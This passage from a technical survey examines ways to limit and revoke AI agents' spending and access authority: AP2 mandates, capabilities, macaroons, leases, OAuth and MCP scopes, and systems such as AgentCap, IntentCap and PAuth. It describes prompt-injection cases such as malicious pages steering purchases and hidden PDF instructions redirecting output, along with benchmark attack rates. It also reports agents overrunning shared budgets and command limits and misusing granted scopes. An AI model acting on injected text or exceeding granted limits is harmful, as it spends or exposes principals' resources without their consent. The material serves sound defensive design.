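AP2 has a rule against this. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it has received a receipt rejecting the first attempt. In the rejected purchase above, the error receipt allows the agent to try again. However, the rule binds the agent, which AP2 regards as a potential attacker. AP2 therefore assigns enforcement to the conventional part of the agent's software, which controls the signing key and must keep the receipts out of the model's reach. AP2 allows but does not require credential providers, card networks and payment processors to reject overlapping mandates. Whether $500 is a firm limit on the total therefore depends on the agent company's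 code or on an optional check by someone else.

AP2 defines a cumulative cap called `payment.budget`, which sets a maximum for all payments under one mandate. The party that checks it must add each new payment to the total already spent. The designers intended it for use with `payment.agent_recurrence`, a condition that allows repeated payments, such as 12 monthly ones. In principle the ticket buyer could use both conditions, with a budget of $500, but somebody other than the agent would have to keep the running total. This becomes harder when several agents share a budget.

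AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent complete its task, which may be well before the user's own deadline. If the tickets are already on sale, the agent might need only an hour, as in the documentation's sample mandates. A Friday expiry would then leave the mandate usable for days unnecessarily. If the agent has to wait for tickets to be released, Friday may be right. An expiry is recommended but not required, so a mandate without one is still valid.

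AP2 version 0.2 largely lacks revocation. It defines no message that withdraws a mandate and no list of withdrawn mandates for merchants to check. The documentation recommends that the agent's software let users manage their active mandates and notify them of what it is doing. That works when the user has changed their mind and the agent is working properly, but if the agent has been hijacked, the user has to rely on it to give up its own copy of the mandate. A credential provider can invalidate payment tokens it has already issued, and a user could ask their bank to block the card, but neither step revokes the mandate itself. Until AP2 has something better, users have to rely mostly on the cap and the expiry to limit unwanted spending, which is a good reason to take its advice on short expiries seriously.

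Version 0.2 also leaves out delegation between shopping agents, so it has no standard way for one agent to pass another a mandate with less authority. Google's published code samples demonstrate the sequence of messages, but they use simulated payment services, so they are not evidence of how well the limits hold up against real fraud.

### Any result inside the limits is valid

Both designs reject results outside the signed terms and accept everything else. In the cross-chain order, a solver that could deliver 499.50 USDC can therefore deliver 498 and keep the difference, which is how it makes money.

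Competition between solvers can reduce this problem. Services that use ERC-7683 may set the price with a Dutch auction, which starts with terms that favor the user and gradually makes them better for solvers until one accepts. A solver that waits for the worst permitted price risks losing the order to one that accepts sooner. The user still signs a minimum, but doesn't have to rely on it to get a fair deal.

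AP2 has nothing similar, because one agent does the choosing. The agent has no built-in reason to pick bad seats, but it can misjudge them, and a malicious page can steer it towards them. According to AP2's documentation, the conditions limit the worst financial outcome even when the model chooses badly. For the ticket buyer, that outcome is still $500 spent on seats with a blocked view.

The user can narrow the agent's choice only in ways that the merchant's software can check. In AP2's own example, a ticket buyer wants to be close to the main stage, but none of the conditions in version 0.2 can express "close". The user could list the codes of every acceptable seat, but that takes time and requires a seating plan. Developers can also define new conditions, such as a maximum distance from the stage, but if a merchant's software doesn't recognise a condition, the merchant must treat it as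 failed. A more precise mandate could therefore block the purchase until sellers support the new condition.

Receipts do not settle the matter afterwards either. They can prove which conditions the user signed and which tickets the agent bought, but if the agent bought a bad seat at a permitted price, both records would support the merchant. AP2 leaves liability for such a purchase to the payment networks.

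## How does capability security limit and withdraw authority?

AP2 checks each purchase against a list of terms. Capability security, an older approach, limits what a program can reach. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object, such as a file or a payment account, and permits its holder to use that object in particular ways. A program without a capability for an account cannot send it a request.

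According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a computer that would run many people's programs at once. Each running job had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to one object and specified what the job could do with it, such as read a block of memory but not change it. A job could start another job and pass it capabilities from its own list, optionally with fewer rights, but it could not pass on rights it lacked.

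Most software relies instead on ambient authority, which a program holds only because of who is running it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro define it in *Capability Myths Demolished* as authority that a user exercises without selecting it. On Unix, for example, a program gives the name of the file it needs to open, and the system checks whether the person running the program may open it. An agent logged in as its principal has ambient authority over everything in the account.

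Some computer scientists have considered access control lists and capabilities equivalent, since a system could store the same table of permissions by object or by program. Miller and colleagues object that the table leaves out how permissions change as programs start, stop and pass authority on. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved formally in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different.

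### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the standard example of what ambient authority can do. Tymshare sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

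The compiler was a "confused deputy" because it had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and no way to specify which it was using. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but users sometimes had good reason to write to the directory that held the billing file, and that directory also held other sensitive files. Tymshare then added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

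Capabilities remove the ambiguity. The compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging file. A user who has no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it, and can't make the compiler write to it by supplying only its name.

An AI agent with its principal's login is in much the same position as the compiler, because it acts with the principal's authority on text that other people wrote. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, calls the result "confused deputy 2.0", in which crafted text redirects an agent without breaking any access rule.

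Capabilities help less with a language model than with the Tymshare compiler. The compiler was conventional code, so a programmer could make it use each capability for the right purpose. A language model reads the principal's request and a malicious web page as one stream of text, and it may use a valid payment capability for an order that the page suggested. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but doesn't guarantee it. Still, an agent whose only capability is for buying tickets to one concert cannot buy gift vouchers, even if a malicious page misleads it.

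### A sub-agent with $200

An agent that splits up its work needs to pass on some of its authority. Forbidding this tends to backfire, as Bucci and colleagues argue in their report on delegation. An agent that is barred from delegating can still share its secret key or relay the other agent's requests as its own. Both workarounds hide who acted, and sharing the key usually gives away more than the one permission needed. It is safer to allow delegation and enforce attenuation at every step, so that no agent can pass on more authority than it has.

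One way to enforce it is the macaroon, a token that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed for web services. It contains an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. The service that issues the macaroon computes the first signature from the identifier and a root key, K, that it keeps secret. After that, each signature becomes the key for the next:

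**new signature = HMAC(previous signature, new caveat)**

Suppose the principal has an account at the concert's box office with a saved payment card. The box office issues a macaroon for the purchase, and the main agent asks a sub-agent to watch for a returned ticket costing up to $200.

| Added by | Text | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Box office | Identifier 7318 | s0 = HMAC(K, text) |
| Box office | This concert, two tickets at most | s1 = HMAC(s0, text) |
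| Box office | Price at most $500 | s2 = HMAC(s1, text) |
| Box office | Before Friday, 18:00 | s3 = HMAC(s2, text) |
| Main agent | One ticket at most | s4 = HMAC(s3, text) |
| Main agent | Price at most $200 | s5 = HMAC(s4, text) |

The main agent adds the last two caveats without contacting the box office, then gives the sub-agent the full text and s5 but none of the earlier signatures. If the sub-agent tries to buy a $240 ticket, the box office recomputes the chain from K, confirms that it ends in s5, and tests every caveat. The price is under $500 but over $200, so the purchase fails. The sub-agent could add "price at most $1,000", but the box office would still apply the $200 limit. The sub-agent would need s4 to delete that limit, and it cannot work out s4 from s5.

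The price caveat, like AP2's limit on each payment, applies to one request at a time, so the sub-agent could buy two $150 tickets in separate requests and spend $300. To prevent this, the box office would have to keep a running total of spending under the sub-agent's macaroon and another of all spending under identifier 7318.

Only the box office can verify this macaroon, because verification requires K and anyone with K could also forge one. A bank could not check it, whereas AP2 lets merchants and payment companies each check a mandate. Birgisson and colleagues describe a version with public-key signatures that others could verify, but favour HMAC for its speed. They measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC and 458 for RSA, a common public-key signature. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief can use a copy unless a caveat ties it to something the thief lacks, such as a particular device.

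### Taking a capability back

Miller and colleagues argue that an object's owner can grant revocable access by handing over a go-between called a forwarder, a solution Redell described in 1974. This is their answer to the long-standing objection that capabilities cannot be revoked. They accept that once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, not even the object's owner.

Suppose the principal's software holds a capability for a payment account. It creates a forwarder with two parts, a relay that passes requests to the account and a switch that turns the relay off. It gives the agent the relay and keeps the switch. The agent can use the relay as if it were the account until the principal's software turns it off. If the agent has given the relay to a sub-agent, the sub-agent loses access at the same moment. If the agent instead creates a second forwarder that passes requests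 to the first, and gives the sub-agent only the second relay, it can cut off the sub-agent without losing its own access.

Each forwarder adds a step to every request that passes through it, so a long chain of delegation can be slow. KeyKOS and EROS, two operating systems built on capabilities, reduced the delay by storing where a chain led. The owner also has to set up the forwarder in advance, because they can't control a direct capability after giving it away. If the agent and the account are on different machines, someone has to keep the forwarder running between them.

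The objection is correct for tokens that work like keys, which a holder can copy and present directly. Macaroons are close to this, and OAuth tokens raise a similar difficulty. Revoking either depends on the service that checks it. The box office could delete the root key for identifier 7318, but that would stop the main agent as well as the sub-agent. To keep the option of stopping only the sub-agent, the main agent could add a caveat to the sub-agent's macaroon that requires recent proof from a revocation service. Birgisson and colleagues call this a third-party caveat, and the proof can itself be a macaroon that lasts only seconds.

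### Leases

A lease expires automatically, whereas a forwarder cuts off access only when someone switches it off. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. They designed leases to keep workstations' copies of shared files up to date, not to prevent misuse.

In one example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a file. During that time it can reuse its copy without asking the server, and the server lets nobody change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes, the server can allow changes once the lease ends. Leases are useful to an agent's principal because the agent's authority ends even if nobody can reach the agent.

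Short leases need frequent renewal. If the holder makes R requests a second and the lease lasts t seconds, each renewal covers the request that triggered it and about R × t more:

**share of requests that need a renewal = 1 ÷ (1 + R × t)**

Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second in their own system, so with a ten-second lease about one read in ten needed a renewal. Total server traffic was only 4.5% higher with ten-second leases than with leases that never ended. Short leases suit agents for the same reason. An agent that makes one request a second renews a ten-second lease every 11 requests and a 100-second lease every 101. The longer lease reduces traffic slightly, but if the principal ends the authority by refusing to renew, the agent may keep it for up to 100 seconds instead of ten.

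The holder has less time than the lease states. Gray and Cheriton subtract the time the lease takes to arrive and an allowance for clocks that disagree. If a five-second lease takes one second to arrive and the clocks may differ by two seconds, the holder can rely on it for two seconds. An agent that ignores this will have requests refused near the end of the lease.

### AgentCap and the eight calls

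Two systems from late 2026 apply these ideas to language-model agents. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, November 2026) describes a system in which conventional software issues a new capability for each tool call. The operator first writes a policy. When the agent proposes a call, it declares a purpose from a permitted list. A policy engine checks the purpose, whether the agent has completed any required earlier steps, and whether the new capability would form a forbidden combination with others the agent holds. It also checks where sensitive details came from. For example, it rejects a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent read.

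If the policy engine approves a call, it issues a signed token for one action on one resource. A separate gateway verifies the token before the call reaches the tool. AgentCap's sample policy for a bank lets an agent send money once within 30 seconds. Its "budget" counts calls rather than dollars, so the policy does not limit the size of the payment.

The most useful result for bounded intents comes from a small controlled test in which Suresh and Gao gave an agent a legitimate task and an injected attack designed to trigger three malicious calls. They compared AgentCap with ambient authority and with a simpler system that had only a lifetime and a budget.

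| Authority | What got through |
|---|---|
| Ambient | All three malicious calls |
| Lifetime and budget only | **Eight calls**, until the budget ran out |
| AgentCap | The legitimate task and none of the malicious calls |

The simpler system allowed all eight calls because they were within its time and quantity limits. The exact number matters little, because it depends on the size of the budget. A budget of two would have stopped the agent after two calls, but would not have ensured that they were the right two. Any limit that only counts calls would have the same weakness, so time and quantity limits do not replace limits on scope. This is one constructed scenario, so it cannot show how often such attacks succeed.

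The larger tests used two public collections of tasks in which attackers use outside text to try to hijack an agent. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases in areas such as banking and travel, and InjecAgent has 1,054.

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in task completion when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
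| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Some of the remaining attacks only required the agent to write something, which a check on tool calls cannot stop. Others used details the policy had failed to protect. The checks added well under a millisecond.

These results are strong, but Suresh and Gao had the advantage of writing the policies from the tool descriptions and the benchmarks' own user tasks. They left the policies unchanged during the tests, but real principals ask for things that no policy writer has seen. They also tested Progent, in which a model writes a policy for each task. Without attacks, Progent completed 68% of AgentDojo tasks and AgentCap completed 78%. Progent often failed because its policies blocked legitimate details that they didn't cover. Suresh and Gao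 ran each condition once and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

AgentCap can also revoke authority automatically. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8. A refused or abnormal call multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal call closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three bad calls in a row reduce a new agent's score to 0.27, and the system then revokes all the authority the agent holds. This is faster than waiting for a person to notice, but it can be harsh. The sample bank policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so by these formulas a single refusal would block a new agent's payments until it had made about 79 normal calls.

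### IntentCap

AgentCap needs someone to write a policy for each kind of work. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, in which a language model drafts the authority for each task. The draft is a lease that specifies the tool, the target, the other details of the call, an expiry and a budget. IntentCap treats the draft as untrusted, and conventional software checks it before the action takes effect. Each use counts against the lease.

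The main check is where each part of the lease came from. The user's request determines the goal, the destinations and any approvals. Workflow instructions determine the procedure, and a tool's description determines the form of the call. Tool results and documents can supply data but cannot set a destination or widen a permission.

In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and post an issue, a kind of public note, in a named code repository. One PDF contains hidden instructions to post the issue in an attacker's repository instead. The model may well draft a lease for that repository, but the checker refuses it because the repository's name isn't in the user's request. The text of the issue can come from the PDFs because it is only data.

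Zheng and colleagues tested the checker by replaying events from four benchmarks. It made no unsafe approvals across 3,746 security-sensitive events. When they merged the four sources into one trusted block of text, it wrongly approved 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. That figure is partly due to the benchmarks, which contain many attacks where outside text supplies a detail that only the user should choose. Still, it suggests that the checker depends on keeping the sources separate, not only on a short lease. Replaying events also doesn't show whether a working agent would finish its tasks. The researchers have not yet measured how often attacks succeed against a live agent, how much delay the checks add, or how well the system resists attackers who target its labels.

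The rule about destinations would restrict the ticket request, much as it did in AP2. The principal named no seller, so the agent could not pay one it found online unless the principal had approved a way of choosing sellers.

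## How far can OAuth scopes limit an agent?

An AI agent that works in its principal's email, calendar or code repository usually gets access through OAuth, the standard behind the tokens that thieves took from Drift. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes OAuth as a way to give an outside application limited access to a web service with the owner's approval. The limits depend on what access the service lets applications request and how long it lets them keep it.

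### From consent screen to revocation

Suppose the ticket agent needs to use the principal's account at the box office. The box office defines two scopes, `seats:read` for looking at seats and `orders:create` for buying tickets.

1. The agent's software opens the principal's browser at the box office's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and lists the scopes it wants.
2. The principal logs in there and sees a consent screen with the name of the software and the scopes. They approve or refuse.
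3. If they approve, the authorisation server returns a one-time code. The agent's software exchanges it for an access token and often a refresh token.
4. The software attaches the access token to each request. The box office's ordering system, which is the verifier here, checks that the token is valid and covers the operation.
5. When the access token expires, the software sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and gets a new access token. The principal doesn't need to be present.
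6. The principal can end the arrangement by disconnecting the software in their account settings. Nango's *Google OAuth invalid grant*, a help page from a company that builds such connections, notes that at Google this immediately invalidates all the associated tokens.

Unlike a shared password, this lets the principal cut off one application without disturbing the others.

### One consent, 8,760 tokens

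Access tokens often last about an hour, but the software can repeat step 5 to get a new one for as long as the refresh token works. Over a year, a single click on the consent screen could produce 24 × 365 = 8,760 consecutive one-hour tokens. The short life of each token limits a thief who has only that token, but it doesn't limit the agent.

**longest possible access = life of the refresh token + life of one access token**

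If access tokens last one hour and the refresh token expires on Friday at 18:00, the agent could renew at 17:59 and keep access until 18:59, unless the server shortens the last access token.

Refresh tokens often have no fixed expiry date. Watson (2026), in a draft for the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, notes that OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on whether they expire. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) lists four ways a refresh token can end at Google: the user revokes access, the token goes unused for six months, the user changes their password (if the token covers Gmail), or the account has too many live tokens. An agent that renewed its access every five months could therefore keep it for years after the concert.

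Services can set stricter rules. The same article explains that an organisation using Google's cloud platform can set a session length that also limits refresh tokens for the platform. An earlier version of Watson's draft would have barred any refresh token from outlasting the user's authorisation, which assumes that the authorisation has an end date.

### Permission to transfer, and $100 to Bob

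Limiting how long an access token lasts solves only part of the problem. Google tells developers that they can use one token repeatedly for similar operations, and the scope defines which operations count as similar. The scope `orders:create` covers every order the account can place, so it does not limit an agent to two tickets, one concert or $500.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". A bank with ordinary scopes can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers. If the user agrees, the token also allows a transfer of $5,000 to a stranger.

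The bank could define narrower scopes, such as `transfer_up_to_500`, but with 200 payees and ten bands of amounts, it would need 2,000 scopes to cover every combination. The bands would also be loose, since "up to $500" allows $499 when the user asked for $100. And some amounts aren't known when the user gives consent. If the task is to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, the amount depends on what balance the card company later reports.

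### The ticket request in OAuth

The first two difficulties come from choosing scopes off a fixed list. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define an alternative, also known as RFC 9396, in which an application sends a structured description of the access it wants. The description goes in a field called `authorization_details`. For the two concert tickets it could look like this:

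```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "https://boxoffice.example/ticket_purchase",
      "locations": ["https://boxoffice.example/orders"],
      "actions": ["purchase"],
      "identifier": "concert-2291",
      "maximumTickets": 2,
      "maximumTotal": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "500.00" },
      "purchaseBefore": "2026-12-11T18:00:00Z"
    }
  ]
}
```

Every object needs a `type`. The standard suggests `locations`, `actions` and `identifier` as common fields, and the box office would have to define the last three itself. The authorisation server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise. It shows the terms to the principal, attaches them to the token and makes them available to the ordering system, which has to enforce them.

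With these fields, OAuth can carry a bounded intent. The deadline also solves the refresh problem, because a token that the agent renews on Saturday can no longer buy anything. As with AP2's budget, the total can be enforced only if the ordering system adds up all purchases under the grant. An example from Lodderstedt and colleagues shows the risk, though they don't mention it. A user approves one payment of €123.50 to a merchant, and the application receives a one-hour access token and a refresh token. Unless the bank records that the payment has gone through, the application could make it again.

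Developers can also request too much access by combining permissions in one object. "OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests" (Lodderstedt et al.) applies every action in an object to every data type in it, so a request for "read" and "write" on "contacts" and "photos" covers all four pairings. An application that only needs to read contacts and add photos has to send two separate objects.

Attenuation, which means passing on only part of a grant, is harder because each service defines its own fields. There is no standard way to tell whether one grant is narrower than another. For example, "write" may include "read" on one service but not on another. An authorisation server therefore needs specific rules for each type before it can safely let an agent attenuate a grant.

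A general shopping agent also has to know the field names each box office uses. Applications currently depend on private arrangements with each service for this. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from June, proposes a way for them to look the names up.

Sharma and colleagues object that the values in such a request must be fixed in advance, so a task with many steps requires a series of confirmations. This criticism is fair for the credit card balance but weaker for the tickets. The principal doesn't know the ticket price beforehand and wants a cap. A type can contain a maximum, so one approval covers any purchase up to that amount. An exact amount is better for sending $100 to Bob, and RFC 9396 can express that too.

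### Tokens for a single action

Another extension, token exchange (RFC 8693), lets software send the authorisation server one token and receive a different one. The ticket agent could exchange a token that allows reading seats and buying tickets for one that allows only reading seats, then give the new token to a sub-agent. The agent needs the server to do this, whereas the holder of a macaroon can narrow it without one. The server's policy determines what the new token allows, so the exchange doesn't guarantee a narrower token.

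*Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) uses token exchange to issue much narrower authority. The agent's software first proves its identity with a credential from the platform it runs on. The server then grants only the permissions that the software requests and policy allows. The resulting root token holds the most authority the agent can have. The agent can pass on narrower versions of it, and each action needs a transaction token that lasts a few seconds.

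The transaction token contains a short code computed from the action. In simplified form:

**code = hash(tool, details of the call, target)**

As with AP2's checkout hash, any change to the order produces a different code, so the ordering system rejects the changed order. The design also uses a signed list of revoked tokens. Verifiers check a stored copy instead of fetching the list for every request, so a revocation takes effect only when they update their copy. This delay matters for the longer-lived root token, but hardly at all for tokens that last seconds.

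If the agent declares the right purchase and then reads a malicious page, its token still works only for that purchase. If it reads the page first, it can declare the wrong purchase, and it will get a valid token if the root token and the server's policy allow that purchase. A broad root token therefore still gives the agent broad authority, divided among narrower tokens. Coetzee accepts that the design does not judge whether a declared action is wise.

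The proposal is an early, individual submission to the OAuth working group, which has not adopted it, and its intended status is "Experimental". The July 2026 version, the fourth under this name, expires on 20 January 2027, and the IETF asks people to cite such drafts only as work in progress. It corrects two substantial errors in the previous version, including a citation of OAuth's security guide as if it were a specification for transaction tokens. The proposal is better evidence of where standards work is heading than of what services will support.

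### How MCP's scopes build up

Many agents connect to services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI application use outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software kits. Downloads include automatic installations, so this is not a count of users, but it is large enough to show that a default in MCP affects many agents.

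Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, builds on OAuth. An agent should start with the scopes a service requires for the first request and ask for more when it needs them. If its token doesn't cover an operation, the service should refuse and name the missing scopes. The agent's software then asks the user for a new token, a procedure called step-up authorisation.

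The software should request the old scopes together with the new ones. If the ticket agent later has to change the delivery address, its authority grows like this:

| Operation | Scope that the box office requires | Scopes that the software requests |
|---|---|---|
| Look at seats | `seats:read` | `seats:read` |
| Buy tickets | `orders:create` | `seats:read`, `orders:create` |
| Change the delivery address | `account:write` | `seats:read`, `orders:create`, `account:write` |

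The procedure adds new scopes to the earlier ones because the service may list only the scope for the current operation, and a token with that scope alone would break the agent's earlier work. But the procedure never removes scopes, so the agent can still edit the account after the address change, and a refresh token could preserve that permission long after the concert.

Step-up authorisation also does not stop an agent from misusing a scope it already has. WorkOS's *MCP*, an article from a company that sells login software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database with a scope its user granted three hours earlier. MCP has no standard way for a server to make the user confirm they are still there.

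An agent's initial request can also be too broad. If a service's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the agent's software requests every scope on the service's published list. That list should contain only what basic use requires, but Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* names publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. The guide defends the fallback because general-purpose software can't judge which scopes it needs, so the authorisation server and the user should decide. It also warns that users abandon consent screens with too many scopes. A user who approves the whole list gives the agent standing authority over everything on it, even though the software followed the rules.

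When a service asks for more scopes, the guide offers three approaches. The one it calls "recommended" requests more than the minimum, adding related scopes that often go together so that the user sees fewer prompts. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026), an August draft from Huawei, goes further and has the agent request all the scopes for a workflow at once. The user is interrupted less, but the ticket agent would have permission to spend money while it was still reading web pages to compare seats.

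Many connections also fall outside the rules. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and a tool server that runs on the user's own computer should take its credentials from its environment instead. Those credentials may be a key in a settings file, with whatever permissions that key has.

### PAuth and the quarter of a balance

Sharma and colleagues propose replacing the choice of scopes altogether. In their system, PAuth, the user authorises a task once by signing its text, and each service determines which calls the task requires. The services prompt the user about anything that doesn't follow from the task.

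Suppose the task is: if my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account.

1. The agent sends the signed text to both companies. At each, a language model translates it into a short program in a restricted language. The model sees no web pages or other outside data that could contain an attack.
2. Conventional software extracts from the program a rule for each call the company expects. The researchers call this an NL slice, for "natural language". Chase's rule permits a transfer to the Citi account of a quarter of the balance, on condition that the balance is over $1,000.
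3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record, which the researchers call an envelope, that also states how it produced the figure.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides by four and allows the payment.

If a malicious page had changed the amount to $301 or the recipient to John, Chase would have asked the user about that transfer. The agent cannot alter the balance without invalidating Citi's signature. PAuth can therefore handle an amount that nobody knew when the user gave permission. Neither scopes nor RFC 9396 can express such an amount in advance.

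To test it, the researchers put together 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping, mostly from AgentDojo. They added 634 malicious calls, which changed amounts or recipients, used tools the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. They also rewrote tasks that were vague or referred to other files. For example, "check and update my rent payment" became an instruction to set the payment to 1,200.

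| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Malicious calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | **71 of 100** | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Blocked" here means the service asks the user, who might still click "approve". The results were the same in AgentDojo and OpenClaw, an agent program people run on their own machines. Most runs used GPT-4.1 for the translation, and three other models also made no errors on the parts of the test they were given. The cost averaged between 0.2 and 3.8 US cents per task, and each service must pay it separately.

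The 71% is the more useful figure for ordinary requests, because people often leave out the details that the rewritten tasks supply. The perfect record against malicious calls is not very surprising, because once the program is correct, the service compares exact values and a wrong amount or recipient cannot match. The test therefore depends mainly on the translation, and the researchers acknowledge that their tasks were favourable to it.

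PAuth argues that a bad translation is usually harmless, because a faulty rule is unlikely to match a malicious call by accident. That is persuasive for random errors, but the agent and the bank may use similar models and could misread an ambiguous request in the same way. The agent would then make the wrong payment, and the bank's rule would allow it. PAuth relies on the user to review the task text carefully, but the text would look fine to the user.

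PAuth has other drawbacks. Every service sees the whole task, so a bank might learn why its customer wants the money. Each service also needs a language model and must prevent an agent from replaying an approved call in another session. For the concert, PAuth could enforce "the cheapest two tickets, if they cost at most $500 together", since the box office can compute the answer from its own prices. If the task were "two good seats", the agent would have to go back to the principal, because no service can calculate in advance which seats a model will consider good.

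### The case for building on OAuth

OAuth has the great advantage of already being in use. Users know its consent screens, services can already issue and revoke tokens, and developers have working software to support it. AP2 and capability systems need new software at merchants or around tools before they can protect anyone. An ordinary OAuth scope is also narrow enough for some tasks. An agent summarising a week's appointments needs little more than read access to one calendar, and a short-lived grant without a refresh token would limit it well.

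Services can tighten OAuth gradually. RFC 9396 allows ordinary scopes and `authorization_details` in the same request, so a box office could keep `seats:read` and use `authorization_details` only for purchases. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an organisation could adopt PAuth without changing existing websites by running a trusted go-between that checks each call against the task and forwards approved calls with ordinary OAuth tokens. However, anyone who took over the go-between would have the full authority of those tokens.

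The terms in a token limit an agent only if the service checks them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that the two main unsolved problems are enforcement at each call and limits on the combined effect of separately permitted actions. A ticket token may contain a $500 maximum, but an ordering system that checks only whether the token is valid will accept an order for $5,000. The service has to define the fields, explain them on the consent screen and keep the running total, while much of the benefit goes to the customer who connected the agent.

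## What must be checked at the moment of action?

A verifier can't enforce every limit from the grant alone. Enforcing a deadline requires a clock, enforcing a cap on total spending requires a record of what everyone using the grant has already spent, and enforcing a revocation requires notice that it happened. A service that has only some of these can enforce one limit well and another not at all.

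The deadline is the easiest limit to check, because any verifier can use its own clock without contacting anyone, as long as it doesn't accept the time from the agent. If the clock runs three minutes slow, a mandate that should end at 18:00 ends at 18:03. A maximum for a single payment is also simple to check, because the price is in the order. Totals and revocations are harder because they depend on events that happen after the principal signs the grant, often on someone else's computer.

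### Two sub-agents and one $500 grant

Suppose the main agent gives copies of a $500 grant to two sub-agents so that they can search different ticket sellers. Each finds a pair of tickets for $400. Each seller's verifier confirms that the signature is genuine, the deadline hasn't passed and the price is below $500. Both sales go through, and the principal spends $800.

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that separate checks cannot protect a shared budget. With a budget of 10 and nothing yet spent, two agents can each pass a check for a purchase of 6 and spend 12 between them, even though both checks were correct on the information available.

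Showing agents the running total may not be enough to keep them within a shared limit. Heng gave a team of three agents a task with 20 command runs to share, and the team exceeded the limit in all five trials. When the agents could see the running count, they still exceeded the limit in four out of five. When the software around them kept the count and refused the 21st command, every trial stopped at exactly 20, and average progress on the task did not fall. Five trials per condition is very few, but a limit enforced by the software doesn't depend on how the agents behave.

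Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, proposes a remedy for budgets in general. A signed grant states the limits, and one shared database keeps the balance:

**remaining = total − spent − reserved**

For the two sub-agents, it would work like this:

1. **Reserve.** The first sub-agent requests $400. In one indivisible step, the database checks the time on its own clock, any revocation and the remaining balance, then reserves the money. That leaves $100, so the second sub-agent's request for $400 fails.
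2. **Admit.** Immediately before the payment goes out, the database checks the time and any revocation again. It then moves the $400 from "reserved" to "spent".
3. **Reconcile.** The payment software records what happened. If it can't tell whether the payment went through, the $400 stays spent.

The last rule is hard on a principal whose payment did fail, but an early refund can cause overspending too. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a grant that gives two workers one unit each, enough for one payment. Worker B spends its unit. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling software assumes that A has failed and returns its unit to the budget. B spends that unit, and then A's original payment completes, which makes three payments under a grant for two. Zhu and Wang therefore require proof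 from the payment gateway that the action did not happen before they release money, however much time has passed.

Unrelated ticket sellers are unlikely to share a database, so a wallet company or card issuer that handles both payments would more naturally hold the balance. Alternatively, the main agent could split the grant instead of copying it, giving each sub-agent $250 and keeping nothing. Zhu and Wang show that if workers lose contact, they can safely keep spending only from shares set aside for them in advance. But with the grant split, neither sub-agent could buy a $480 pair, which the original grant would have covered.

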